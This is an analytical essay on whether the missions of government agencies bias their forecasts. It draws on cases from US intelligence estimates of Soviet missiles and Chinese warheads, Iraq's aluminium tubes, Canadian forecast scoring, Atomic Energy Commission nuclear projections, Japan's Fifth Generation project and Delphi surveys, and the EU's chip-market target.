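Better information ended the argument. In August 1960 the first successful spy satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In spring 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax, and that summer new pictures identified two ICBM complexes. On 6 September the CIA's acting director, Cabell (1961), told the White House in his *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* that the agency's estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high. Two weeks later the agencies agreed on 10 to 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though the Air Force dissented with an estimate of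 about 50. The agencies forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, which was right. In a later estimate in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, they counted 105 to 120 working launchers in October 1963.

Presidential orders do not explain these estimates. Eisenhower was trying to hold down military spending, so high figures did not help him. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, but an estimate he received in his first year in office found that it did not exist. Inside the Air Force, the effect of the institution's mandate is harder to separate from that of direct orders, because Kaplan describes its intelligence officers as under constant pressure to fit their estimates to the service's budget.

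### Team B

After 1961 the errors changed direction. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that most of the Pentagon's public forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s had been too low. Critics concluded that the CIA had become complacent. In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders, proposed that independent experts assess the same data as the CIA, and George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, agreed. Three panels, known together as Team B, wrote rival assessments. The most influential panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and argued that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

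The panel's claims about weapons held up poorly. It expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. In the report that the CIA later released, the panel found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. Air Force officers had reasoned similarly about missing launch sites sixteen years before. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and historian of Soviet policy quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, judged that virtually all of the panel's criticisms had proved wrong. Podvig (2008), in *The window of vulnerability that wasn't*, used Soviet records to argue that the missile programme of those years never gave Moscow the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike.

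*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a release of interviews from a Pentagon-funded study, describes a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry analysis that found Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret documents, concluded from the interviews that Team B was wrong and that the CIA's conventional analysts had also misunderstood Soviet ideas about nuclear war.

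An internal government review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, found much of Team B's criticism justified, in particular the complaint that the agencies made too little effort to understand Soviet motives, but called the charge of consistent underestimation far too simple. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, accepted some of the technical criticisms but objected that the organisers had drawn the panel on objectives from only one segment of opinion.

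Team B provides only limited evidence about the effect of mandates. Its members were assigned to challenge the CIA's estimates, but the organisers also chose people who already distrusted those estimates, so it is hard to separate the effect of the assignment from that of the selection. The episode is better evidence that outsiders can be more biased than the agency they are checking.

### Chinese warheads

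The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) works for the Pentagon, which has to plan against the weapons the DIA counts. In *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads*, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that tracks nuclear arsenals, found that the agency's estimates for China had generally been higher than those of other agencies, sometimes extraordinarily so. In 1984 the DIA projected that China would have as many as 818 warheads by 1994. The CIA's three estimates in the 1990s were all much lower.

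| Forecast | Warheads forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| DIA in 1984, for 1994 | up to 818 | 140–157 (DIA, 1999) |
| DIA in 1999, for 2020 | 358–464 | low 200s (Pentagon), 320 (Federation of American Scientists) |
| DIA in 2019, for about 2029 | at least double the "low couple of hundreds" | more than 600 in 2024 |
| Pentagon in 2021, for 2027 | up to 700 | about 620 in 2026 |

In 2019, when the DIA's director said that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, Kristensen advised scepticism because of the agency's history of worst-case predictions. The advice was reasonable, but China passed 400 warheads by 2022. According to Defense News' *China leading rapid expansion of nuclear arsenal, Pentagon says* (2024), the build-up forced the United States to more than double its earlier estimates of the pace. The forecast was technically correct because "at least double"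 was a lower limit, but it was far too cautious, and anyone who planned on 400 warheads for 2029 was badly wrong.

China has outpaced only recent estimates of its nuclear arsenal, and it still has fewer warheads than the DIA expected it to have by 1994. Some nonetheless now argue that the Pentagon is biased toward underestimating the arsenal. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) quotes Anthony Cotton, the former head of US Strategic Command, as saying that China had outpaced every previous estimate.

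China's recent build-up weakens the case for a constant upward bias, but the older forecasts were still too high. The DIA predicted rapid growth in 1984, 1999 and 2019, and growth on that scale came only after the last forecast, which may have been right only because the agency kept predicting growth. In 1999, though, the agency argued that American missile defences would lead China to build more missiles, and Kristensen accepts that this came true to some extent. Chinese leaders had probably not yet decided to expand so fast when the earlier forecasts appeared, so no method would have revealed the decision.

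The next estimate to test is the Pentagon's projection that China will have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think the projection simply extends the growth of 2019 to 2023. The Pentagon has reported slower production since then and has stopped repeating an earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035. To get from 620 warheads in mid-2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would need to add about 85 a year, close to the pace of its fastest years.

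Outsiders also can't fully check the counts. Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos that China is still filling. They warn that official and unofficial estimates can draw on each other until a number looks well confirmed. In 2020 the Pentagon's estimate and the Federation of American Scientists' differed by a hundred warheads. *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report* (2020), published by the Federation, attributes part of the gap to the Pentagon counting only "operational" weapons. By 2026 the two estimates had converged, but this is weak confirmation because the Federation's relies partly on the Pentagon's.

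### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In early 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of very hard aluminium from Hong Kong, as the newspaper investigation *Alluminium tubes* recounts. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the type of uranium needed for a bomb. Specialists at the Energy Department, which was responsible for American centrifuges, thought the tubes were more likely casings for small artillery rockets.

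The agencies voted on whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a Washington group that studies nuclear programmes, about ten agencies had one vote each in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002. The CIA, which believed the tubes were for centrifuges, won with the support of the DIA, the National Security Agency and several military intelligence agencies. The Energy Department dissented, as did the State Department, which deferred to Energy's experts. Most of the voting agencies had no centrifuge specialists, so the vote was weak evidence of what the tubes were for.

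The evidence favoured the dissenters. The CIA and DIA argued that Iraq's willingness to pay high prices showed how much it valued the tubes. But Brookings' *Technical difficulties* reports that an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department a price higher than Iraq's. The Senate's 2004 inquiry concluded that the available information had indicated the tubes were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. After the invasion, inspectors found no revived centrifuge programme.

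According to a book passage in National Review, the CIA assembled experienced centrifuge builders from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who judged the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. But when the Senate committee asked why the CIA had left the Energy Department out of one set of tests, the agency's centrifuge expert answered that the CIA had been "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". This was a plain admission that the analyst was testing for one answer.

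The Energy Department knew far more about centrifuges than the CIA did, and that expertise alone could explain why it was right. Its mandate may also have helped, since the CIA had a duty to warn of an Iraqi bomb and the Energy Department did not. The CIA had also been embarrassed in 1991, when inspectors found an Iraqi nuclear programme much larger than it had estimated, and so had reason to fear a second miss. The Energy Department's own record was mixed, because it accepted on other grounds that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme.

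Political pressure is the other obvious explanation for the mistake, as senior officials were making the case for war. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the analysts it interviewed denied that pressure had changed any of their judgements, but it added that they had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt. The CIA's analysts had concluded in the spring of 2001, well before the administration decided on war, that Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The mistake therefore probably did not begin with an order, though the climate may have made it less likely to be corrected.

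### Canadian forecasts, scored one by one

Famous failures are a poor sample because historians rarely write about estimates that proved correct. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) provides the best evidence on ordinary intelligence work. It covers every judgement in the reports that one division of a Canadian assessment unit wrote on the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the division's 15 analysts had given numerical probabilities for their forecasts, such as a one-in-ten chance that a country would start a war within six months. Two outside experts then determined what had happened.

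Of 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes, 94 percent fell on the correct side of 50 percent. The analysts were also well calibrated, with stated probabilities that differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because the analysts were underconfident. The simple correction that best fit the record moved a forecast of 75 percent to 90 percent, and one of 25 percent to 10 percent. The underconfidence was greater on questions that mattered more to policymakers. This suggests that fear of being wrong about something important led these analysts to hedge, whereas under a threat-inflation account it would have led them to sound alarms.

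In the study, the average probability that the analysts gave was within one percentage point of the share of events that occurred, so they did not overpredict events in general. This doesn't settle whether they overstated threats, because the events include both alarming developments and reassuring ones, such as a leader failing to win an election. Testing for that would require sorting the forecasts into warnings and reassurances and scoring the two groups separately.

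Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the study but questioned how far its results generalise. Fifty-nine percent of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96 percent less than a year, whereas the long-range forecasts that fared badly in Tetlock's earlier research often covered five years or more. Many of the questions may have been easy, since the analysts scored almost perfectly on more than half of them. Experts rated the difficulty of the questions afterwards, when they could have known the answers. A scoring rule that penalises misses and false alarms equally would also give an excellent score to an analyst who failed to predict a world war but got everything else right.

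Mandel and Barnes had also anticipated the objection that they had left out the awkward cases. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities had no clear outcome, and another 16 percent of all forecasts had no numerical probability because the analysts had used words such as "could". When Mandel and Barnes included these forecasts with neutral scores, accuracy fell only slightly. Barnes had managed the division, which is a reason to want other studies. The two repeated the exercise on 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), where the scorable forecasts used words such as "likely", and again found good calibration and underconfidence.

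The Canadian unit's good calibration is the strongest evidence against the view that intelligence agencies routinely exaggerate, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that mandates bias forecasts. The unit reported to the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and had no aircraft to buy or programme to defend. One would expect its analysts to be well calibrated even if a mandate like the Air Force's does bias forecasts. A scored record from a service that also buys weapons would be the most useful comparison, but hardly any such records exist. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy at all.

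The vagueness of American intelligence reports has made their accuracy hard to score. One study found that the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market, where employees bet on events, was more accurate than their written reports. Because the reports contained few numbers, the researchers had asked readers to infer probabilities from the text. Mandel replied in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* that the inferred probabilities closely followed the readers' own opinions, so the study may have measured the readers' accuracy rather than that of the reports.

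Agencies that don't know the direction of their errors may also correct the wrong ones. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock observe that training warns analysts about overconfidence but almost ignores underconfidence. They worry that this training will make assessments vaguer without making them more accurate.

### Analysts' reports of pressure

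The files for recent years are still closed, and the main evidence is what analysts tell investigators. In 2015 analysts at US Central Command, which was running the war against Islamic State, complained that their superiors were making the campaign look more successful than it was. A command that reports on its own war has a reason to understate the enemy's strength, whereas critics expect a warning agency to overstate it. In that year's survey of analysts across the intelligence agencies, 40 percent of Central Command respondents said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. Central Command's results were much worse than those of other agencies and commands.

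Investigators disagreed about the cause. A task force of House Republicans reported in 2016 that the command's intelligence had been consistently more positive than other agencies' analysis of the same war. This comparison is a better test than the survey because it concerns the reports themselves. But Republicans had an interest in showing that the Obama administration was misleading the public. Democrats on the House intelligence committee found no evidence that the White House had asked for more positive reports. In 2017 the Pentagon's inspector general, after interviewing about 120 witnesses, did not substantiate the most serious charge, that senior officers had falsified intelligence. The inspector general did confirm that many analysts believed the intelligence was distorted, and criticised how the command's intelligence leaders had managed them.

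A January 2021 report shows how analysts themselves can slant intelligence. Barry Zulauf, the ombudsman who handles complaints about politicised analysis for the Director of National Intelligence, examined work on foreign interference in the 2020 election. Analysts of Russia told him that managers were holding back or softening their findings because the Trump administration did not want to hear them. He found that analysts of China had hesitated to describe Chinese activity as interference, partly because they disliked the administration's China policy and did not want to support it. The two groups also defined "influence" and "interference" differently, so their reports were not directly comparable. These problems could have slanted the reports even if every statement in them was true.

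In 2025 the pressure on analysts came closer to direct orders. In April the National Intelligence Council wrote that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, contradicting the administration's justification for deporting Venezuelan migrants. Emails that became public show that a senior aide to the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, asked for a rewrite so that opponents could not use the document against Gabbard or the president. The council kept its conclusion, and in May Gabbard dismissed its acting chairman, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. In June the Defense Intelligence Agency judged, in a preliminary assessment, that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while President Trump was saying they had obliterated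 it. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, citing a loss of confidence.

This pressure came from particular officials who had stated the answer they wanted, not from the agencies' mandates, since their legal tasks and budgets had not changed. Any resulting slant should therefore fade after those officials leave, whereas the Air Force's high missile figures outlasted a change of president. If punishment lasts long enough, its effect can become hard to distinguish from that of a mandate, because analysts who expect to lose their jobs over an unwelcome finding have a new reason to avoid one. But the council's analysts and the DIA's both reported what they believed, so the cases are evidence of pressure and, so far, of resistance to it. It will be hard to tell whether later assessments have become more agreeable to officials until outsiders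 can read the drafts.

Testimony also has limits that no investigator can remove. A survey measures perceived distortion, and an analyst may mistake heavy but ordinary editing for political interference. Angry analysts may be more likely to respond, and frightened ones less likely. The experiments on forensic experts suggest that testimony can also miss bias that people don't notice in themselves, since the experts who had absorbed their client's point of view were unaware of it. In 1960 the Air Force's intelligence officers used Soviet doctrine and history to defend their figures with evident conviction, and some may never have felt pressure towards a number they already believed.

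## Forecasts by agencies that promote an industry

An agency that promotes an industry forecasts the results of its own programme, whereas Air Force intelligence officers were guessing about weapons that others were building. The agency therefore has better information than the officers had, and a stronger reason to be optimistic. If promoting the industry biases its forecasts, the predicted quantities should be too high and the predicted dates too early.

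### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to foster the civilian use of atomic energy and to control it. The AEC paid for reactor research, licensed the reactors that electricity companies built, and forecast how many they would build. In February 1974 its planning office published *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000*. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the lowest forecast in that report was 850 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. That was almost nine times the country's actual capacity in 2000, which was about 97 GW.

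The table compares this forecast with earlier ones and with a 1975 update by the AEC's successor, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). The outcomes come from official US statistics.

| Forecast | Year forecast | Capacity forecast (GW) | Outcome (GW) | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC 1962 | 1970 | 5 | 7 | 0.7 |
| AEC 1962 | 1980 | 40 | 52 | 0.8 |
| AEC 1967 | 1980 | about 80 | 52 | 1.5 |
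| AEC 1974, low case | 1985 | 230 | 79 | 2.9 |
| AEC 1974, low case | 2000 | 850 | 97 | 8.8 |
| ERDA 1975, low case | 1985 | 160 | 79 | 2.0 |
| ERDA 1975, low case | 2000 | 625 | 97 | 6.4 |

The AEC's 1962 forecasts were too low, although it was already promoting nuclear power, so its mandate can't fully explain the later errors. The forecasts seem to have followed reactor orders. Electricity companies began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s, and by the end of 1974 they had 232 GW in operation, under construction or on order. That almost exactly matches the AEC's low forecast for 1985, as if the companies would finish every plant they had ordered within about ten years. They later cancelled about half their orders.

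Companies that invested in nuclear power were risking their own money, which suggests that the optimism was not peculiar to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). But they were not fully independent of the AEC, which had subsidised early reactors and told them for years that nuclear power would be cheap. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also forecast too much growth. It expected close to 250 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide by 1980, nearly twice the actual figure of about 135 GW. However, the IAEA promotes nuclear power as well as inspecting it, so it is a poor comparison for testing whether the AEC's promotional mandate biased its forecasts.

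Slow growth in electricity use explains part of the error. American consumption had been growing by about 7 percent a year, a rate that would have increased it about sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. A forecast that assumed the old growth rate would therefore have been about three times too high even if it had the correct nuclear share of electricity for 2000. The other factor of about three came from misjudging nuclear power itself, including the strength of public opposition and the cost and construction time of reactors, about which the AEC had the best information.

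ERDA's update allows a rough before-and-after test of the mandate's effect. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, and *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019) reports that ERDA, which took over its research, did not have the same focus on promoting nuclear energy. ERDA's low case for 2000 was 225 GW below the AEC's. If the change of mandate caused that whole cut, it accounts for 30 percent of the AEC's error of 753 GW. This is probably too generous, because electricity companies were postponing and cancelling reactors at the time, which would have led the AEC to cut its forecast too. But ERDA inherited many of the AEC's staff, whose beliefs may have changed more slowly than their employer's mission, so the comparison could also miss part of the mandate's effect. ERDA's low case was still more than six times too high, so most of the error remained after the reform.

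Congress's auditors avoided this problem by not forecasting a single rate of nuclear growth. GAO's 1979 report *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power* instead examined what widely differing rates would mean for the country's energy supply.

### The reactor accident study

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear reactors and so had an incentive to underestimate their dangers. Yet in 1957 it published a study by its Brookhaven laboratory estimating that the worst accident that seemed credible at a large reactor could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The AEC described such an accident as extremely unlikely, with a chance of about one in a million per reactor per year. That figure came from a poll of experts, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety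 Study*, an article from the American Nuclear Society (ANS), the professional body of nuclear engineers. The AEC conceded that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update. Reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material, and Brookhaven's new estimates, finished in 1965, rose to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The AEC then hired a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, to estimate how likely such an accident was. With very little operating data, the contractor could only conclude that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. As ANS points out, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could then have had two major accidents a year. This upper limit was 2,000 times the AEC's earlier figure, but it mainly reflected a lack of operating experience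 and didn't mean that the risk was that high.

The AEC did not publish the update. WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, writes that the AEC hid the results for eight years because it feared they would increase opposition to new reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists obtained the results in 1973 through a freedom of information request. WISE has reason to interpret the AEC's motives harshly, but the engineers' society describes much the same motive. Its article reports that refuting the 1957 study had become a priority at the AEC, whose chairman Dixy Lee Ray later called the study an "albatross around our necks".

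The AEC could have misled the public even if the figures in its files were accurate. The public did not know what the update contained, so it could not treat the missing figures as bad news. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would also miss a case like this, because the AEC never issued the estimate it disliked.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and two accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, released very large amounts of radioactive material. That rate, one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years, is about 100 times the AEC's estimate and a twentieth of the contractor's limit. The comparison is rough, since American companies never built reactors of Chernobyl's type and neither accident quickly killed people on the scale Brookhaven had calculated.

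### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), whose job was to strengthen Japanese industry, launched the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982 to develop computers that could reason from stored knowledge and communicate in ordinary language. The engineers relied on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine derives the consequences. They also used parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

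Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist whose programming language had influenced the project, recorded its goals at the start and quoted that record in a report written as the project ended (Shapiro, 1992). The ultimate goal was to develop hardware and software suited to the main computer applications of the next decade. The project was also supposed to raise Japan's prestige and answer the accusation that the country only exploited knowledge from abroad. An agency with that second goal would find it hard to announce halfway through that it had chosen the wrong kind of computer.

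Evaluators in 1992 praised the research. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credited the team with showing that logic could serve as a single, efficient framework for designing both hardware and software, and with demonstrating enormous gains from parallel processing. Bibel described his dealings with the project's researchers so that readers could take them into account. This was sensible because specialists in logic programming were best able to judge the work but also had the most to gain from its reputation.

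The project did not produce the computers of the next decade. By 1992 ordinary microprocessors had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted special machines for logic, and companies did not turn the prototypes into successful products. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, replied that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal" and that the main purpose was publicly funded basic research for the benefit of the international community. MITI did invite foreign researchers to take part and publish its results, which gives this claim some support. But the goals that Shapiro recorded also included systems for the major applications of the 1990s, so success at basic research would meet only part of what the project promised, and restating the goal afterwards can obscure a failed forecast.

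The forecasts had much more success abroad as arguments for funding. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take over the computer industry. That year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing programme, and Britain began the Alvey Programme, with a budget of £350 million over five years. The European Community followed with ESPRIT in 1984. Supporters of all three pointed to Japan, whose plan gave officials a rival and a deadline, though these governments might have funded computing research anyway.

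Foreign officials had little experience with MITI's forecasts and little reason to discount them, because a frightening forecast strengthened their own case for funding. They therefore treated MITI's optimistic forecasts as threat assessments and had no need to exaggerate them. Many foreign experts also found the plan plausible, which suggests that MITI shared its main error with much of the field. Artificial intelligence researchers generally expected too much of logical reasoning in the early 1980s.

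### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan's government has collected thousands of forecasts, far more to check than the one outcome of a single large project. Its Science and Technology Agency began a series of Delphi surveys in 1971, and the agency's successors have repeated them about every five years. In a Delphi survey, experts give forecasts over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Each Japanese survey lists hundreds of developments that might happen in the next 30 years, such as a drug that stops cancer from spreading, and the experts estimate when each will happen. According to Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, the government wanted the early surveys to build a common view of priorities that would guide national industry, so they had a promotional purpose as well as a scientific one.

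Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70 percent of the topics in the five surveys published from 1971 to 1992 had come true at least in part. Most of these had come true only in part. The table shows how experts classified the topics about 20 years after each survey. The last column gives the share of topics that respondents had expected to come true relatively soon.

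| Survey published | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Expected relatively soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 1977 | 21% | 42% | 37% | 32% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

Most of these figures come from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). Its chart gives 63 percent as the share of topics partly realised for 1977. The table instead treats 63 percent as the combined share of fully and partly realised topics, following the original tally in Kuwahara, Suzuki and colleagues' *Results of the Sixth Technology Forecast Survey*.

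The drop from 28 to 10 percent does not show that Japanese experts became worse at forecasting. Respondents expected almost a quarter of the 1971 topics to be realized relatively soon, compared with 2 percent of the 1992 topics, so many of the later topics weren't yet due when the experts scored them. Later surveys also asked more often about widespread use than about invention, and scorers find it harder to say when use has become widespread.

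"Partly realised" was a generous category. Kuwahara and colleagues counted a topic as partly realised if at least one of its several aspects had come true, or if part of its stated requirement had been met. They also included topics worded so vaguely that success was open to interpretation. The scorers assessed 549 of the 656 topics in the 1977 survey and found only 114 fully realised. These scorers were experts on the later surveys' panels, and they may have judged their field's old forecasts more generously than outsiders would have.

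The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) extended the scoring to the surveys of the 1990s. Its researchers looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, questioned specialists about unclear cases and then held expert panels. They again found a success rate of about 70 percent, counting partial successes. The scoring is careful but not independent, because the institute has also helped run the surveys.

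Of the 1977 survey's 21 energy topics, 3 had come true fully and 2 partly, or 24 percent, against 83 percent in health and medical care and 94 percent in space. Software did even worse than energy, at 22 percent, though energy might be the best field to look for a promoter's bias, because Japan has little fuel of its own and the 1973 oil crisis had made new sources a national priority. Software had no comparable emergency. Yokoo found that cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport and construction, where a technology counts as realised only after somebody pays for large installations.

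These percentages do not measure whether the experts' dates were too early, which is the error one expects from promoters. Yokoo explains that the scorers did not compare forecast years with actual years because it is often hard to establish when a technology arrived. A substitute is to compare the dates that successive surveys gave for the same topics. *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), from NISTEP, the government's science policy institute, did this for 382 topics that had also appeared in the survey published five years earlier. The average forecast date had moved 6.3 years later, from 2006.8 to 2013.1, so the expected wait had grown. The date was at least three years later for 342 of the topics and at least three years earlier for only two.

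Experts in the 1992 survey expected that scientists would be able to predict major earthquakes several days ahead by 2010. Five years later, they expected it by 2023. Nobody can do it yet. In survey after survey, experts have expected methods of stopping cancer from spreading to arrive in 15 to 20 years.

The comparison between the two surveys is strong evidence of early optimism, but it leaves out technologies that had already arrived, because the organisers repeated only unfinished topics that still seemed important. Japan's economy had also stagnated between the surveys, which could have made experts more pessimistic in general. Anyone proposing a mandate effect would have to explain why the earlier dates were so optimistic even though the survey's promotional purpose hadn't changed.

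Experts also predicted some advances far too late. Yokoo's Japanese version of the article (2010) reports that the 1992 survey listed 46 life science topics for 2010 or later, and that 29 of them had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early. In the best-known case, respondents to the 1997 survey expected cloning livestock from ordinary body cells to become practical in 2015, but shortly after they filled in the questionnaire, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Yokoo attributes such errors to the Delphi method, which reports the middle of the group's answers and so hides the views of a far-sighted minority.

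Repeating the questions modestly corrects for optimism. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round delayed the expected date for about a fifth of the topics, typically by two or three years. These delays are small compared with the 6.3-year slippage.

### Optimism among those closest to a technology

Tichy (2004), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used German and Austrian Delphi surveys from 1993 and 1998, in which respondents rated their own expertise on each topic. Those who rated themselves as top experts tended to be too optimistic. Tichy attributed this to their personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to put a technology to use and spread it. He still thought self-rating was a good way to identify experts.

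This finding matters for promotional agencies because they employ and consult these people. An agency could ask the best-informed scientists in the country, report their answers faithfully, and still publish dates that are too early. The bias would come from whom the agency consults, and the agency's mandate would be responsible only if it led the agency to consult insiders when a different mandate would have led it to ask more widely.

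The Austrian survey, however, looked mainly 15 years ahead from 1998, according to the *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), so most of its forecasts had not come due when Tichy wrote. He could show that top experts were more optimistic than other respondents, but not yet whose dates were more accurate. Kondo and Hiromatsu studied the Japanese surveys in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology* (1997) and concluded that limiting the answers to experts makes the forecasts more reliable. Both findings can be true, since experts' forecasts may cluster more tightly around a date that is too early.

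Being close to a technology can give people a stake in it, but it can also teach them its problems. Japan's 1997 survey put similar questions to panels from different fields, and the panel closer to a technology was sometimes more optimistic and sometimes less. Materials experts expected artificial muscle material in 2012, while health experts, who would have to put it into patients, expected artificial muscles for limbs in 2020. By contrast, resource experts, who knew most about power plants, expected the first practical use of power generation from hot rock deep underground only in 2021, while marine scientists expected a similar system to be in widespread use in 2011.

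People tend to give desirable events too high a probability. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, propose a procedure for estimating, after a survey is finished, how much this tendency has affected the results. An agency could publish the adjusted figures beside the originals so that readers could see how much of the forecast depends on respondents' wishes.

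### Europe's 20 percent of the chip market

Shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic convinced the European Union that it depended too heavily on chips from other continents. In 2021 the European Commission set a 2030 target for the EU's production of advanced and sustainable semiconductors, which the Council of the European Union words as "at least 20% of world production in value". The Commission proposed the European Chips Act in 2022 to help reach the target, with an estimated investment of 86 billion euros, according to Belga's *EU's microchip strategy "needs urgent reality check", says Court of Auditors*. The Council and the European Parliament adopted the Act in September 2023.

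According to EUbusiness, the Commission's own July 2024 forecast was that the EU's share of the world market would rise only from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030, despite a large increase in manufacturing capacity, because other regions were also building factories. If the world market doubles in that time, Europe would have to produce about four times as much by value to reach the 20 percent target, whereas the Commission's projection implies about 2.4 times as much. Europe could therefore expand its industry quickly and still miss the target by more than 8 percentage points.

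*The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), published in April by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's independent auditor, called the target "overly ambitious" and very unlikely to be met. It noted that the Commission has limited powers and money of its own, so the result depends mostly on member states and private companies, and on energy costs, raw materials and skilled workers. A few large firms dominate the industry, so one cancelled project can set back the whole sector. In July 2025 Intel dropped its planned factory in Magdeburg, Germany. If the Commission had counted on that factory, even its forecast of 11.7 percent may be too high.

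By the definitions used for other agencies, the 20 percent was a target rather than a forecast, so missing it will not be evidence of a biased forecast. The Commission's forecast was unflattering to its own policy, which counts against the idea that promoters always publish what helps them. The timing was much more convenient for the Commission, because the forecast appeared ten months after lawmakers voted on the Chips Act. The European Court of Auditors found that the Act had gone ahead without an impact assessment, the study in which the Commission normally sets out the likely effects of a proposed law. Lawmakers therefore knew the target when they voted but had no official estimate of what the Act would achieve.

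A target is easily mistaken for a forecast when it gives a quantity and a year and no other official number exists to compare it with. Its qualifications also disappear as people repeat it. The Council's text refers to advanced and sustainable chips, but the figures usually compared with the target, 9.8 and 11.7 percent, cover the whole chip market. Evertiq's *Europe's semiconductor target appears out of reach* (2025) describes the goal as a 20 percent share of the global market. A supplier deciding whether to open a branch in Dresden may then treat 20 percent as the expected size of its future market, although the Commission never estimated that Europe would reach it.

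### Can a hopeful forecast make itself true?

Promoters can reply that accuracy is the wrong test. A confident forecast can bring about the future it describes by leading companies to invest, and a cautious one might have prevented that future. Cuhls makes the strongest version of this argument, for the Japanese surveys. She argues that they are meant to help people shape the future and should not be judged by how many of their topics came true. A survey may succeed by leading a government to drop a technology, which the scorers would record as a failure. Some topics also came true because of the survey. In 1972, for example, ministries used its results to signal to companies that they should bet on the fax machine.

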